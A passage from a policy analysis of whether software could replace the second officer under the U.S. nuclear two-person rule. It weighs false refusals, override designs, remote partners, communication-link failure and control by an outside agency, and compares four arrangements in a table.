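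False refusals are much more serious in a launch, and identical software could make them happen everywhere at once. Suppose each of a Minuteman squadron's five crews would wrongly refuse one valid order in 100, independently of the others. Blocking the launch would take at least four refusals, which would happen about once in 20 million orders. Now suppose all five centers use the same program, and a shared flaw makes it refuse one valid order in 100. All five would refuse together, blocking the launch once in 100 orders.

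Commanders who feared that the software might block a valid order would want a way to override it. If Bruce Blair was right that Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman codes to zeros, commanders have already given up one safeguard for that reason.

The two-person rule would then depend on who held the override. If one officer on site held it, that officer could act alone. The program might stop 999 of every 1,000 wrong acts in testing and still stop none that this officer was determined to commit. It would catch honest mistakes and record each override, but the record would be of little use after a launch.

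The Department of Defense's general guidance on uncrewed systems favors this kind of override. Under its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a human operator should always be able to revoke authority delegated to AI. That makes sense for a drone that behaves unexpectedly, because taking back control makes it safer. But a software partner has no real power to refuse if the person it is checking can revoke its authority.

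Requiring two people to agree to an override would preserve the rule, but both would have to be available at once during a launch. If a second qualified officer has to stand by, the software saves little. Having no override would keep one officer from acting alone, but nobody could reverse the software's decision when it wrongly refused.

Maintenance units could adopt a compromise similar to the one-person bypass on some aircraft, which nobody can start in flight. If the software broke, a commander could suspend it before the next job and assign a second technician, but the technician already at work would not be allowed to switch it off.

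### Four arrangements compared

The table compares what four possible arrangements would provide. In the first, software replaces the second officer. In the second, both officers stay and software is added. In the third, the second officer works remotely over a communications link. In the fourth, software replaces the second officer, but an agency outside the Air Force builds and controls it.

| Function | Software replaces second officer | Software joins two officers | Second officer works over a link | Outside agency's software replaces second officer |
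|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being seen | A recording but no colleague | A colleague and a recording | A colleague watching by camera | A recording that another agency controls |
| Noticing | Errors that designers defined or trained it to recognize | The same, plus two people if they stay alert | Whatever a person can see through the sensors | Errors that designers defined or trained it to recognize |
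| Authenticating | Exact comparison of codes | Exact comparison and two human checks | Human check of a separate copy | Exact comparison of codes |
| Second physical action | Can withhold permission but not give human consent | Two human actions | Human action that travels as a signal | Can withhold permission but not give human consent |
| Intervening | Blocks steps it controls | Blocks steps, and people can step in | Blocks steps and can talk to the officer on site | Blocks steps it controls |
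| Reporting | Automatic for events it detects | Automatic, plus reports from two people | Human reports while communications work | Automatic reports to another agency |
| Sharing responsibility | One officer and the software's builders | Two officers, who may blame the software | Two officers | One officer and the outside agency |
| People on site if the software or link fails | One | Two | One | One |

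Software would work best as a substitute for the second person in maintenance with a fixed sequence of steps, where its refusal can stop the job until somebody investigates. It would need sensors to confirm each step, and a second technician close enough to take over if it failed. Even then, it would not match a human partner who noticed a problem that the software's designers had not foreseen.

This arrangement is much less suitable for a launch center. Under the U.S. Air Force criteria, only intentional operation of the authorization and launch controls may launch a missile, and no other system may authorize a launch or start the sequence. Software that turned the second key would break that rule. If the software could only withhold permission, one officer would be the only human consenting to the launch, and a single-person override would remove even the software's veto.

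Adding software alongside two officers is the only one of the four arrangements that leaves two people on site if the software fails. They could bypass it together and continue under today's two-person rule, so the override would not leave one person able to act alone. The software could also catch a misread code that both officers had missed.

The main weakness is that this doesn't reduce the crew. It also adds another source of false refusals, and the officers might check less carefully because they trust the program. The software would have to prevent more errors than it caused by making them less careful.

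Unlike software, a second officer working remotely can recognize an odd situation, question a colleague and take responsibility for the decision. Distance may even help, because intruders who threatened the officer on site could not threaten the remote officer at the same time. Designers could also keep each officer from hearing the other's conclusion before both had checked the order.

Minuteman crews already check one another from separate launch centers. The U.S. Air Force also uses a more limited remote check during some launch center maintenance, when the team must confirm a seal's serial number with people off site. But reading out a number is far simpler than following a colleague's work, and a remote partner would miss anything outside the cameras' view.

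The communications link is the main weakness. In its guide to uncrewed systems, the Department of Defense recommends that a system return to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communications for a set time. Some of the nuclear criteria follow the same principle. An aircraft's release lock must close again when the crew withdraws consent, and a missile system must stay in or return to a safe state if a component in a critical signal path fails.

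During maintenance, the safe response to a lost link is to secure the weapon and wait, but during a launch, waiting could mean failing to carry out a valid order. If the officer on site could continue alone whenever the link failed, the risk that the two-person rule exists to prevent would return, and a dishonest officer would have a reason to want the link to fail.

The same guide recommends requiring two separate messages to fire a weapon from an uncrewed system, and they should not both come from the platform that launches it. However, one operator may send both, so the measure protects well against a stray signal but does not require a second person.

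**Software that an outside agency controls.** The best argument for outside control is that an Air Force commander could not order the agency to make the software less strict, and an Air Force insider would find the software harder to alter. The National Security Agency (NSA) already has a similar role, developing tamper seals for the Air Force. The Air Force also accepts the NSA's own certification of the hardware and software that the NSA supplies for nuclear weapons, without a further design certification.

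Accepting an outside certificate means one fewer organization examines the product. The agency might also share the Air Force's mistaken assumptions. Repairs could take longer because the unit could not make them itself.

Deciding who should control the software is harder. If the agency could block a launch, a mistake by the agency could stop a valid presidential order. But if the Air Force could overrule the agency, the arrangement would lose much of its independence. Running the software remotely would make it depend on a communications link, while running it on site would require the agency to control who maintained it.

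### What people have proposed so far

Public proposals about AI in nuclear forces have mostly concerned warning, planning and communications. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agencies agree on how to assess AI before using it in nuclear command or stockpile work. It also recommends testing AI with human operators in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would work well for a software partner, but the memo does not discuss replacing the second person.

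The Pentagon's guide to uncrewed systems comes closer to describing a substitute. It proposes "deterministic checkpoints", points at which a person or a predictable program reviews what an autonomous system plans to do and can intervene. Because the checking program is predictable, engineers can verify it even if the system it checks is too complex to verify fully. This resembles an automated partner, but the program would check a machine's plan rather than a person's actions, and the guide does not cover the special rules for nuclear weapons.

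Leveson's proposed ban on AI in nuclear command systems would rule out using a learned model as the second person. Neither she nor the two documents above evaluated a specific plan to replace that person with software. Officials may have considered the idea in private. Unauthorized launch analyses would be a natural place to examine it, and the 1996 manual restricted those to people with a strict need to know.
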